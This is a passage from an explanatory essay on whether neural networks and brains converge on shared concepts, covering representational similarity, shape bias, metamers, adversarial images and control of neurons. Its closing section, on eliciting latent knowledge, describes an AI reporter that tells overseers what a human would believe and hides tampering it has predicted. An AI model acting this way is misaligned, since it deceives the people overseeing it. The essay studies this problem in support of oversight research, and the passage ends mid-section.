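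Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since two systems with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but two systems with the same neighbours can differ in geometry. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the Platonic hypothesis claims the strictest kind of agreement, while the evidence for it, overlap between neighbours, shows one of the loosest.

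### Same outline, different details

Koepke and colleagues doubt that image and text models agree in detail even on which items are nearest neighbours. In a set of 1,024 photographs, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the few other vehicles, so two models can agree because they have little else to choose from. With millions of photographs, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car.

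Koepke and colleagues increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between an image model's and a text model's lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the lists grew with the data set, always containing 1% of the items, the agreement between image and text models stayed stable. Image and text models therefore agree on broad regions but not on close neighbours. Koepke and colleagues add that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the EPFL group's "local" agreement is coarse as well.

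Koepke and colleagues tested whether short captions had prevented finer agreement by using AI-written descriptions of ImageNet photographs, up to 500 words long. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. It reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between good vision models when measured with representational similarity analysis (RSA), compared with 83% to 92% when measured with CKA, which depends more on strong features. The three strongest dimensions alone gave an RSA score of 0.75, and including the rest lowered the score to 0.55.

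The weaker dimensions contain more than noise, since six language models from different families ordered the items within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models therefore agree in detail when they learned from the same kind of data, but mostly on the broad structure when they learned from different kinds, which is good evidence that the details depend on training conditions. However, within single categories, models of images and text reached 77% to 85% of the agreement between vision models. That is a higher share than for all the photographs together, so their disagreement can't be only about fine distinctions.

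Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to test whether the original trend had continued. It had not continued on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where newer models kept improving but their agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. It did continue in part on two benchmarks closer to predicting ordinary text.

In a November 2026 reply, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general-knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful captions written by people for another set of photographs. It was still 0.59 after the researchers shortened the careful captions to a tenth of their length, so the content of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Scores on a mathematics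 test did not correlate significantly with agreement.

The reply makes the trend more credible but doesn't answer the coarseness objection, because Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024. The two trend results are compatible, since there can be an overall correlation even if the newest models have plateaued.

The way a model learns also affects how closely its representations match those of other models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies models that learn by matching pairs of related inputs. It proves that two such models, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to a rotation if the data depict one world and the pairs relate the same states of that world. Predicting the next word, as language models do, is an inefficient way to learn representations that match those of vision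 models. A text model trained on suitable pairs matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. The theorem requires both a shared world and a suitable way of learning, so neither explanation is enough by itself.

### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, proposes more modestly that learners with similar data and similar pressures arrive at similar concepts, which may change if the architecture, the training or the strength of optimisation changes. The post compares this to the evolution of body shape. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes independently because both had to swim fast and efficiently. But the shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid, which lack one, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies.

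Some of the pressures apply very widely. Computation always takes resources, so every learner benefits from compressing its data. An apple has around 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a learner that treats it as one object often needs only a few numbers, such as position and momentum. According to the post, even aliens would probably have concepts of objects and arithmetic, while "chair", "money" and "promise" are likely mainly in systems that study human life or learn from human data.

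On this account, most evidence for natural abstractions is also evidence for convergent ones, but not the reverse. Similar systems may learn similar concepts because the systems are alike, not because the concepts reflect the structure of the world. The post's main example is image classifiers. Their concept of an apple matches ours on ordinary photographs but not on images altered to fool them, and training them on several resolutions at once brings it closer to ours.

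The post's main concern is moral concepts. Some people believe that the AI model Claude Opus 3 learned a general concept of goodness. If that concept is natural, it should still match ours when people rely on it heavily. If networks converge on it only under narrow conditions, it could match our concept in nearly every case anyone has checked and still diverge from it under strong optimisation. The post leaves open which is true.

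A commenter on the post questions whether the two hypotheses differ. They argue that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are close to universal, so nearly all capable learners should converge, even those with different senses. But the commenter guesses that "good" as humans understand it is not a natural abstraction.

The basic pressures are very general, as the objection says, but they can have different results on different data. The best way to compress captions may not be the best way to compress photographs. The models that Koepke and colleagues compared had all learned to represent their data efficiently, and the data described much the same world, yet the models organised the details differently. These pressures therefore seem to guarantee less similarity than the commenter suggests, at least for learners trained on only one kind of data.

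*An Ontology of Representations*, another LessWrong essay, raises a similar doubt about the data. It argues that AI systems are converging on the statistics of a human-scale world, filtered through human instruments and theories. A photograph, for example, records roughly the light our eyes can see, from a place and at a moment that someone chose. Networks trained on millions of photographs could all learn the same concepts even if there are other good ways to divide up the world. Testing this would require systems trained on data from quite different instruments or scales, but most brain comparisons use networks trained on ordinary photographs.

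### The same photographs with different labels

Researchers can also keep the photographs and change what a network has to learn from them. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) replaced ImageNet's 1,000 categories with between 2 and 64 broad classes. They took an existing network, such as CLIP, and found the direction in which its responses to the photographs varied most. They split the photographs at the median along that direction to make two classes. Adding a split along the direction with the next most variation made four, and each further split doubled the number. They then trained hundreds of networks from scratch on these labels.

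In RSA comparisons, networks trained on only eight classes matched monkey IT cortex and the human ventral stream as well as or better than networks trained on all 1,000. Encoding models showed a similar trend. An eight-class network also matched similarities derived from people's odd-one-out choices better than every other model in the comparison, including CLIP. Networks trained on only 10,000 photographs with coarse labels matched people's choices more closely than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

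The results depended on which classes the networks learned. When Mehta and Bonner derived the classes from raw pixels, which separates images by properties such as brightness and contrast, the networks matched the brain less well than an untrained network did. Mehta and Bonner also trained networks on eight classes defined by three hand-chosen distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or not, and indoor or outdoor. These networks matched the human brain data as well as 1,000-class networks did, and matched people's judgements better.

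RSA scores rise when a network separates broad categories, so the comparison with people's choices partly measures that separation. The failure of the networks trained on pixel classes is more informative. They had the same design and saw the same photographs, so exposure to images of the world was not enough to produce brain-like features. The learning task also had to depend on the right distinctions, as the convergent hypothesis would predict.

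A defender of natural abstractions could reply that sorting images by brightness doesn't require a model of the world, so training on that task shouldn't be expected to produce one. Classes derived from DINOv3, which learned from unlabeled images, also gave broadly similar results, so useful distinctions don't have to come from human category names. Those distinctions could still come from what people choose to photograph.

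### Local intrinsic dimension

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, looked for a property that the converging networks have in common. Local intrinsic dimension measures how many independent ways an image's representation can vary among its near neighbours. If T(j) is the distance to the *j*th nearest neighbour and *K* is the number of neighbours, the estimate is

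m = 1 / [average of log(T(K) / T(j)) for j from 1 to K − 1]

With three neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4, *m* is about 1, as it would be for points on a line. With neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4, it is about 4.7. A space with many dimensions has much more room far from a point than close to it, so most of the point's neighbours are nearly as far away as the furthest one.

Yu and colleagues compared vision networks with one another and with brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Networks with a lower local dimension classified images better, agreed more with the most accurate network and better predicted activity in visual cortex. Elmoznino and Bonner found an advantage for *higher* dimensionality, but they measured it across a whole representation. This difference in scale may explain the different results, since Yu and colleagues found that dimension was less informative when estimated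 over larger neighbourhoods. Local dimension was lower in larger networks (a correlation of −0.76 with the logarithm of size) and in networks trained on more data.

These findings fit the Platonic hypothesis, since better networks were more similar both to one another and to the brain. But networks with the same type of architecture were notably more similar to one another than to networks of other types. The convergent hypothesis predicts this kind of dependence on architecture. Local dimension did not differ systematically between the types, so it can't explain the gap. A low dimension also doesn't determine what a network represents, since one network could track shape and another texture. The results are correlations, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why local dimension matters.

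### Convergence from hard tasks

The contravariance principle began as the informal idea that hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turned a version of it into theorems about two networks that solve the same task.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that two networks must have matching individual units under two conditions. The first is that a linear map translates one network's activity into the other's just before the nonlinearity φ in each of two neighbouring layers. The second is that the task can't be solved with fewer than *m* of the *d* units in the earlier layer. At least m/d of the first network's units in that layer then have a counterpart in the second, apart from a change of scale. For example, if the layer has 768 units and the task requires 576, at least three quarters of the layer's units match one to one.

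The proof relies on the nonlinearity, φ. A common choice for φ outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a unit's response bends at zero. A linear map can't remove that bend, so if the two networks are still linear translations of each other one layer later, their bends must fall in the same places, and each bend belongs to a particular unit.

A second theorem shows that if two networks agree up to a linear map at a late layer and neither has redundant units, the match extends backwards to earlier layers, one at a time. This can fail, but randomly chosen weights would almost never produce an exception. Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions for approximate matches. They conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

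Yamins and Nayebi say that researchers still have to find out whether brains or networks are minimal, and whether training steers networks towards the rare exceptions. They speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because these save energy. But a classifier and a monkey share a task only loosely, since the monkey's visual system did not develop by sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. If both systems were minimal solutions to the same task, the network units that Muzellec and Kar could not predict from IT cortex should be rare, even allowing for sampling.

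The coarse-label study is another puzzle for the theory, because sorting images into eight classes looks much easier than sorting them into 1,000, yet it produced an equally good match. But in the theory, a task's difficulty depends on how many units it requires, not how many classes it has. Telling indoor from outdoor scenes across a million varied photographs may need most of a network's units. Yamins and Nayebi suggest estimating how many units a task requires by removing units or retraining narrower networks.

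Of the hypotheses discussed here, contravariance gives the most precise account of why two systems would converge, which it attributes to a shared task. Yamins and Nayebi contrast this with the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns *different* tasks in the same world, where they expect much weaker agreement. Their theorems therefore don't guarantee that a system will converge with us if its task differs from ours, even if it is a minimal solution to a very hard task.

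## Does the match survive images made to test it?

Most of the scores so far come from ordinary photographs, in which a stand-in such as fur usually appears together with the animal. To find out which feature a system relies on, researchers need images that show one without the other. They can design such images by hand, or have a computer search for images that a particular network should get wrong if its features differ from ours.

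### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made the best-known images of this kind for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to produce, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. The researchers kept only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated

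shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The figure was about 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, Kriegeskorte suggests thinking of texture as shape at a fine scale. Far more pixels carry information about an object's texture than about its boundary, and a network's first layers detect small local patterns, so texture is easier to learn than shape.

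The networks can learn to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and the network's shape bias rose to 81%. Larger networks have also narrowed the gap without such images. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported a shape bias of 87%.

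But shape bias is a ratio, and it can look human even when a network recognises few shapes. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five top-performing networks classified objects whose outline and texture conflicted. They gave the shape's category on 35% of trials and the texture's on 27%, a shape bias of about 56%. People named the shape correctly on 87% of trials when asked for the shape, and the texture on 56% when asked for the texture. The same ratio for people would be only slightly higher, at 61%, although they recognised shapes about two and a half times as often. The networks received no instructions, but that difference can't explain the gap, because people recognised more shapes than the networks recognised shapes and textures combined.

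*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues against making a system choose between two cues. Its experiments instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much accuracy fell. By this test, convolutional networks rely mainly on *local* shape, such as the curve of an ear, and newer architectures and training methods reduce that reliance. If this is right, these networks differ from people mainly in using small pieces of outline rather than the shape of the whole object.

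### Whole shapes

A visual anagram is a pair of images made of the same pieces, arranged to show a different object in each. A network that registers only the pieces can't tell the two images apart, so it can get at most one right. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) scored 86 networks on how often they recognised both. Scores varied widely, and the best came from networks trained on images alone, such as DINOv2, or on images with captions, such as SigLIP2. When the researchers stopped the best networks from combining information across distant parts of the image, performance collapsed. Because the researchers directly changed how the networks processed the images, this is good evidence that these networks use the arrangement of the parts.

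Another test checks whether a system can join the pieces of an object's broken outline. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people and 1,038 networks black-and-white fragments of objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. People's accuracy ranged from roughly 20% to 80%, depending on how much of the outline they saw. Most networks scored barely above the 8% expected from guessing.

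*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) found that only networks trained on about five billion images came close to people. Someone who saw a new image every second for 16 hours a day would need about 240 years to see that many, so people seem to need much less data. People also recognise an object better from short lines that follow its contour than from fragments with no direction, and networks trained on more images showed this preference more strongly. Training networks to join up contours also gave them a high shape bias.

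In September 2026, a group led by the neuroscientist Biyu He at New York University published a broader test in the journal *iScience*, with Mugihiko Kato as first author. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. Some images were black silhouettes, which kept only the outline. Others showed a patch of texture, such as fur, with no outline. Still others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved its details but destroyed its usual outline.

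No network reproduced the human pattern of success and failure across all the conditions. That alone doesn't show that the networks are poor at shape, because a network could also fail to match the pattern by doing better than people on texture. The more direct evidence is that the networks consistently did worse than people when only the overall silhouette could identify the object. This fits with the better results on anagrams, because a network can still see the pieces of an anagram and recognise how they are arranged, while a silhouette has no internal pieces.

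Researchers disagree about whether more training would fix this. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that texture bias in purely feed-forward convolutional networks comes from their architecture, and that neither more data nor altered images will remove it. ResNet-50's shape bias rose to 81% with the same architecture, which seems to count against this. However, a network might be able to choose the right shape in a cue-conflict image from local pieces of outline, so a higher shape bias does not show that it represents whole shapes.

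### Do the failures outweigh the benchmarks?

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) makes the general case against relying on benchmark scores. Researchers often call deep networks the best models of human vision because these networks classify photographs most accurately and best predict people's errors and brain activity. Bowers and colleagues reply that none of these results tests a hypothesis about which features make the networks succeed. Texture and shape go together in photographs, so a network that relies on texture could predict activity in a cortex that responds to shape. In psychology experiments that vary one property at a time, networks often behave differently from people. Bowers and colleagues think these failures should count for more than the benchmark scores.

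Bayes' rule shows when they would be right. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 90% of networks that share our shape features get a high brain score, but so do 75% of the others. A high score then multiplies the odds that a network shares the features by only 1.2. If 90% of the networks that share them would pass a silhouette test, but only 10% of the others would, failing that test divides the odds by nine. It would take about twelve independent high scores to make up for one failure, and scores on similar photographs are far from independent. These figures are invented, but any test that separates the two groups well will outweigh many that don't.

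The journal published replies alongside the article. In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue that a failed test refutes one network's combination of architecture, training data and objective. Researchers can change any of these and try again. Unlike theories stated in words, networks also make a prediction for any image, so researchers can test them on both photographs and laboratory stimuli.

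The reply is right that one network's failure doesn't count against networks in general, but by the same reasoning, one network's high score doesn't count in their favour. Claims about shared concepts therefore have to name the networks they cover.

Hermann, Nayebi and colleagues (2023) offer a different defence in *For human-like models, train on human-like tasks*. They argue that people don't learn to see by sorting photographs into labelled categories, so a fair test would use networks trained on more human-like tasks. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) supports this argument. It reports the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception, after decades of computational methods falling short. The networks learned from sequences of images taken from different viewpoints, together with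 information about how the viewer had moved.

Changing the task closed one of the gaps, as Hermann and colleagues predicted. The networks may still work out three-dimensional shape differently from people, since the two box machines also agreed on most boxes while relying on different variables. For silhouettes, the prediction remains unconfirmed, because none of the networks in He's study caught up with people.

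### Images a network treats as the same

Hand-made images test only the differences that researchers have thought of, but a computer search can find others. One such search uses the idea of metamers from colour vision. These are physically different lights that look identical because each of the eye's three types of cone responds equally to both. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for the equivalent in networks.

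They took a natural image x and a layer of the network, whose activations can be written f(x). Starting from an image of random noise, x′, they adjusted its pixels to minimise

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

until the layer responded almost identically to both images. Later layers receive only what this layer passes on, so the network's final answer is also the same. If people ignored the same differences between images as the network does, they should recognise the object in x′ as well.

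People usually recognised the metamers when the researchers had matched an early layer, but often found them completely unrecognisable when the match was to a late one. This happened with networks trained with labels, networks trained without them, and networks for sound.

Suppose a layer records how much fur and how many eyes an image contains, but not where they are. An image with the same fur and eyes scattered at random would be a metamer of a photograph of a dog for this layer. The layer would still detect dogs very well in ordinary photographs, because fur and eyes are rarely scattered this way in them.

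To recognise anything, a network has to ignore some differences, such as where a dog appears in the frame. Feather and colleagues tested whether the task explained what the networks ignored by showing each network's metamers to other networks. If every good classifier had to ignore the same things, the other networks should have recognised them. Often they didn't, and they generally failed on the same metamers as people did. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network.

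Adversarial training and some changes to architecture made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but a gap remained. More importantly for the scores in earlier sections, a network's score on standard brain benchmarks was a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were, so a network can predict cortex well and still treat images that nobody would confuse as equivalent.

The test is one-sided, because researchers can't read out every neuron in a person's visual system and search for human metamers in the same way. A network might do just as badly at recognizing some of those. The search also begins with noise and ends with an image that no camera would take. Metamers are strong evidence that a network's category includes things ours excludes, but they don't show how often this would matter with ordinary photographs.

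### Adversarial images

Whereas a network treats very different metamers as the same, adversarial images make it give different answers to two images that look the same to people. In a famous example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

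They explain this as the sum of many tiny effects. A typical network's input consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a unit takes a weighted sum of them, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker shifts each input by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, typically changing the sum by only about 0.04. Ordinary noise is therefore harmless even when a deliberate change of the same size is not, so a test on noisy photographs would miss the problem.

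*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides strong evidence that this weakness comes partly from what the network has learned. The researchers added faint patterns to photographs so that a network would, for instance, label a dog as a cat. They then relabelled the photographs to match the network's mistakes, so the labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained only on these images classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The faint patterns must therefore help to predict the category in real photographs too. Ordinary networks use them for that reason, although people barely notice them.

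People have some sensitivity to the subtle image changes that fool networks. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness levels out of 256. The effect on networks is much larger, since a change that slightly biases a person's guess can completely reverse a network's answer.

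Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make networks respond to such changes more as people do. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, they turned each image into a stack of copies at several resolutions, with small random shifts and added noise. They trained a network to classify the whole stack and combined predictions from several of its layers. An attacker then has to change what the image shows at every scale, including coarse ones where fine patterns average out. Successful attacks on these networks look meaningful to people because the changes start to form recognisable parts of the object the attacker is aiming for. This multi-resolution result is the basis for the convergent abstraction hypothesis's claim that training can bring a network's concept of an apple closer to ours.

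In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) found that the networks were less secure than they first appeared, because the method had partly hidden the information that standard attacks use to find a harmful change. Attacks designed for this defence cut the networks' accuracy on altered images by more than two thirds compared with the original report, using changes that are usually too small to make a person see a different object. The recognisable pictures show that a network's response can depend more on forms people see, but it may still depend on other features as well.

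### Driving a neuron with an image

Researchers use adversarial images and metamers to compare a network with human perception. To compare it with the brain, they can use an encoding model to design images that should produce a chosen response in a neuron, then check whether the neuron responds that way.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a neural network model to design images that would strongly activate neurons in monkey visual area V4. On average, these images made the neurons fire about 40% more than natural photographs did. The model's features therefore matched the neurons' closely enough for its images to drive the neurons beyond their usual responses, which is much harder than predicting responses to new photographs.

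That left open whether other networks with equally good scores could do the same. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version. The experiment had four steps.

1. Record from face-selective parts of IT cortex in two macaques, and fit encoding models from both networks using responses to 800 photographs. At many recording sites, the two networks predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well.
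2. Choose the five most reliable sites in each monkey and ten photographs as starting points.
3. For each site and each network, alter every photograph in 11 graded steps that the network's encoding model predicts will lower, maintain or raise the site's response.
4. Show the images to the same monkey the next day, and correlate the predicted responses with the recorded ones.

| Average correlation | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
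|---|---|---|
| Monkey 1 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Monkey 2 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The images suggest that this is because the adversarially trained network tended to strengthen the contours of a face, while the standard one mostly altered local textures such as hair and fur. Faces in ordinary photographs usually have both, so either feature predicts how a face-selective neuron responds. When the images separated the two, the neurons' responses tracked the contours much more closely than the textures.

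Prince and colleagues also made "controversial" images, for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Testing on these images matters because a single set might have favoured the network that produced it. But the experiment covered only ten reliable sites, all in face-selective cortex, and two networks, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is across IT cortex.

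The group then extended the comparison to more of the leading networks in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), using image sequences designed to take a neuron through 11 firing rates, some far beyond its normal range. Networks that had seemed to predict brain activity equally well differed in how precisely their images controlled it. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, treats control across a neuron's whole range as essential for a true "digital twin", so a model can reach the noise ceiling on photographs and still not meet that standard.

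*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) lists three surprising results from the larger evaluation. Networks that predicted neurons' responses well could not always control them. Networks that failed at control tended to add fine-grained patterns to their images, which had less effect on the neurons. Some networks that could not drive a neuron with their own images could still predict which images from other networks would drive it.

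### Why a good predictor can be a poor controller

The third result seems hard to explain if the failing networks lack the right features. Wang and colleagues explain all three results with a theory of linear regression. A prediction depends on the weighted sum w·x, where x is the list of an image's features and w is the list of fitted weights. The most efficient way to raise the prediction is to change the features in proportion to w. Errors in w that hardly affect the predictions can ruin these changes.

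Suppose a layer has two independent features, whose variances across natural photographs are 1 and 0.01. The neuron responds only to the first, so its true weights are (1, 0), but the regression estimates them as (1, 3). The prediction error is three times the second feature, so the error has a variance of 3² × 0.01, or 0.09. The neuron's variance is 1, so the model explains 91% of it. Yet the angle between the true and fitted weight vectors is about 72 degrees (its cosine is 1/√10).

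Suppose a researcher uses the model to change an image so that the neuron's response rises by 2. According to the model, the smallest change that would do this adds 0.2 to the first feature and 0.6 to the second, since 0.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 2. But the neuron ignores the second feature, so its response rises by only 0.2, a tenth of the predicted amount. The image also becomes very unnatural, because 0.6 is six standard deviations for the second feature. Fine-grained patterns are like the second feature in that they contribute little variance in real photographs, which is why the failing networks added them.

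The same model can correctly predict the neuron's response to another network's images. If a better network produces an image that adds 2 to the first feature and leaves the second unchanged, the faulty model predicts that the neuron's response will rise by 2, and it does. The wrong weight on the second feature causes no error unless that feature changes.

Regression makes this kind of mistake because photographs in which a feature hardly varies contain little information about its weight. If s is the standard deviation of a feature across *n* images and σ that of the noise in the neuron's response, the typical error in an ordinary regression weight is about

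σ / (s√n)

With 25 images and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the weight is 0.2 for the first feature and 2 for the second, so a stray weight of 3 on the second is quite plausible. Many small errors can have the same effect as one large error. A hundred weak features, each with a variance of 0.01 and a stray weight of 0.3, would also give 91% and 72 degrees.

Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, reduces the problem because it shrinks the weights of weak features most. In the example with 25 images, a penalty of 1 would change the fitted weights to about (0.96, 0.6) and cut the angle to 32 degrees. But researchers usually choose the penalty that gives the best predictions for photographs, and errors in the weights of weak features hardly affect those predictions. A real layer also has thousands of weak features. Wang and colleagues use random matrix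 theory to work out which weights will be least reliable, given the number of images, the number of features and the noise in the neuron.

In the theory's example, the network contains exactly the feature that the neuron responds to, but the control test fails because of the weights that researchers fitted. So failing to drive a neuron is not enough to show that a network lacks the brain's feature. Adversarial images and metamers avoid this ambiguity because neither depends on a map fitted to brain data. They show what the network itself responds to or ignores.

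The theory may also explain why adversarial training helps, since the training probably leaves a network with fewer fine-grained patterns for stray weights to act on. Networks trained this way would then differ from other networks, but not necessarily in whether they represent faces.

Wang and colleagues propose, as a next step, limiting the search to changes that resemble natural variation, which could separate the two explanations. In the example, the researcher would change each feature in proportion to its weight times its variance, or (1, 0.03). To raise the prediction by 2, the researcher would add about 1.83 to the first feature and 0.06 to the second, and the neuron's response would rise by 1.83. If a network's images still failed to drive a neuron under this restriction, stray weights on weak features could no longer explain the failure, and it would be much more likely that the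 network had learned a stand-in such as fur.

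## What can these measurements tell someone overseeing a capable system?

A general match between a system's features and ours would be only a start for its overseers. They may need the answer to a particular question about the world that they can't check themselves. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting such answers "eliciting latent knowledge" and explain it with the example of a vault that holds a diamond.

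### The vault

An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and machines. Its core is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video.

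The video would still appear to show the diamond if a thief had swapped it for a good fake or tampered with the camera. But the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal activity to predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft. Researchers could therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads this activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly when people are unsure.

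The three wrote their report at the Alignment Research Center, which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Ontology mismatch makes that map harder to find. The report deals only with questions that have clear answers, which excludes questions such as whether a diamond ground to dust is still a diamond. A reporter fails if it gives a plainly wrong answer about an event whose consequences the predictor predicts correctly.

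### Two reporters with the same training score

One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, finds the parts of the predictor's activity that correspond to the diamond and puts their state into words. Another, the *human simulator*, works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: diamond there? | Human simulator: diamond there? |
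|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | an obvious photograph | no | no |
| A thief replaces the camera's signal with a perfect copy | the diamond | no | yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, but the two reporters always give the same answers in those cases, so training doesn't favor either one. They differ only in the fourth case, which overseers most need to know about. The two box machines posed the same problem because they gave different answers only for the stretched box.

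Mistakes in the labels can even make training favour a human simulator over the direct translator. If people mislabel one video in 100, a simulator that copies their mistakes agrees with every label, while the direct translator agrees with only 99%.

Researchers could try to get better labels by having a trusted person stage thefts that fool other people, then label those videos truthfully. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software flaws that a person might think of. The person staging the theft exploits flaw 9, and an observer who considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. The truthful label would expose a reporter that imitates this observer. But a reporter that imitates someone who checks all 100 flaws would get every label right and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training may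 find useful regularities with less computation than any process that also has to explain them.

Researchers could instead penalise complexity, but this might favour the translator only if the predictor's concepts are close enough to ours. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, which sounds more complicated than looking up a fact. However, its size depends only on how complicated human reasoning is, while the translation can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. For example, if the question is how many people are in a room, the translation gets longer if the predictor represents the room as molecules, longer again if it uses atoms, and longer still if it uses fields. At some point the translation becomes more complicated than the simulator.

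A third idea is to favour reporters that need only the early steps of the predictor's computation. The predictor can compute that a thief has taken the diamond before it computes everything the camera will later show, so an honest reporter could answer sooner than one that gives people's beliefs. The report's counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show a diamond forever, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. People's beliefs are then settled before the theft is decided, so the reporter that gives those beliefs could answer first.

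Christiano and colleagues reject any method for which they can describe one plausible failure. A reader whose review was posted with ARC's announcement objects to this standard and would rather rank methods by how much they reduce the risk. Evidence from vision is much more useful under the reader's standard, because measurements of actual networks can show that extreme mismatches are uncommon but can't rule out the worst case.

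### Making the answers come out true

A reporter can also give wrong answers without simulating a person. Training rewards any interpretation of the predictor's activity that agrees with people's labels, and a large network allows many such interpretations.

Suppose people have labelled 5,000 videos "yes" or "no", and the reporter reads a layer of 100,000 units. As long as no video's activations are a weighted sum of the other videos' activations, some weighted sum of the units will exactly reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. So a perfect fit can't show that the predictor has a variable for the diamond. Newman made much the same objection to Russell.

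Testing on new videos quickly eliminates the arbitrary readings. A reading that is right half the time by luck has about a one in a million chance of getting all 20 new answers right. But if the same people label the new videos, a reading that tracks their beliefs will pass every time. So will a reading that tracks a stand-in for the diamond, such as a glint of light that appears with it whenever nobody has interfered with the camera.

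More labels of the same kind can't fix this, because they don't determine which interpretation is intended. Some of the evidence has to come from the predictor's internal computation. For example, if a variable stands for the diamond, changing it should affect the rest of the computation the way removing the diamond would.

### What brain comparisons would add

Suppose the overseers have the predictor's activations for 1,000 clips and brain scans of people watching the same clips. Five of the clips involve hidden tampering.

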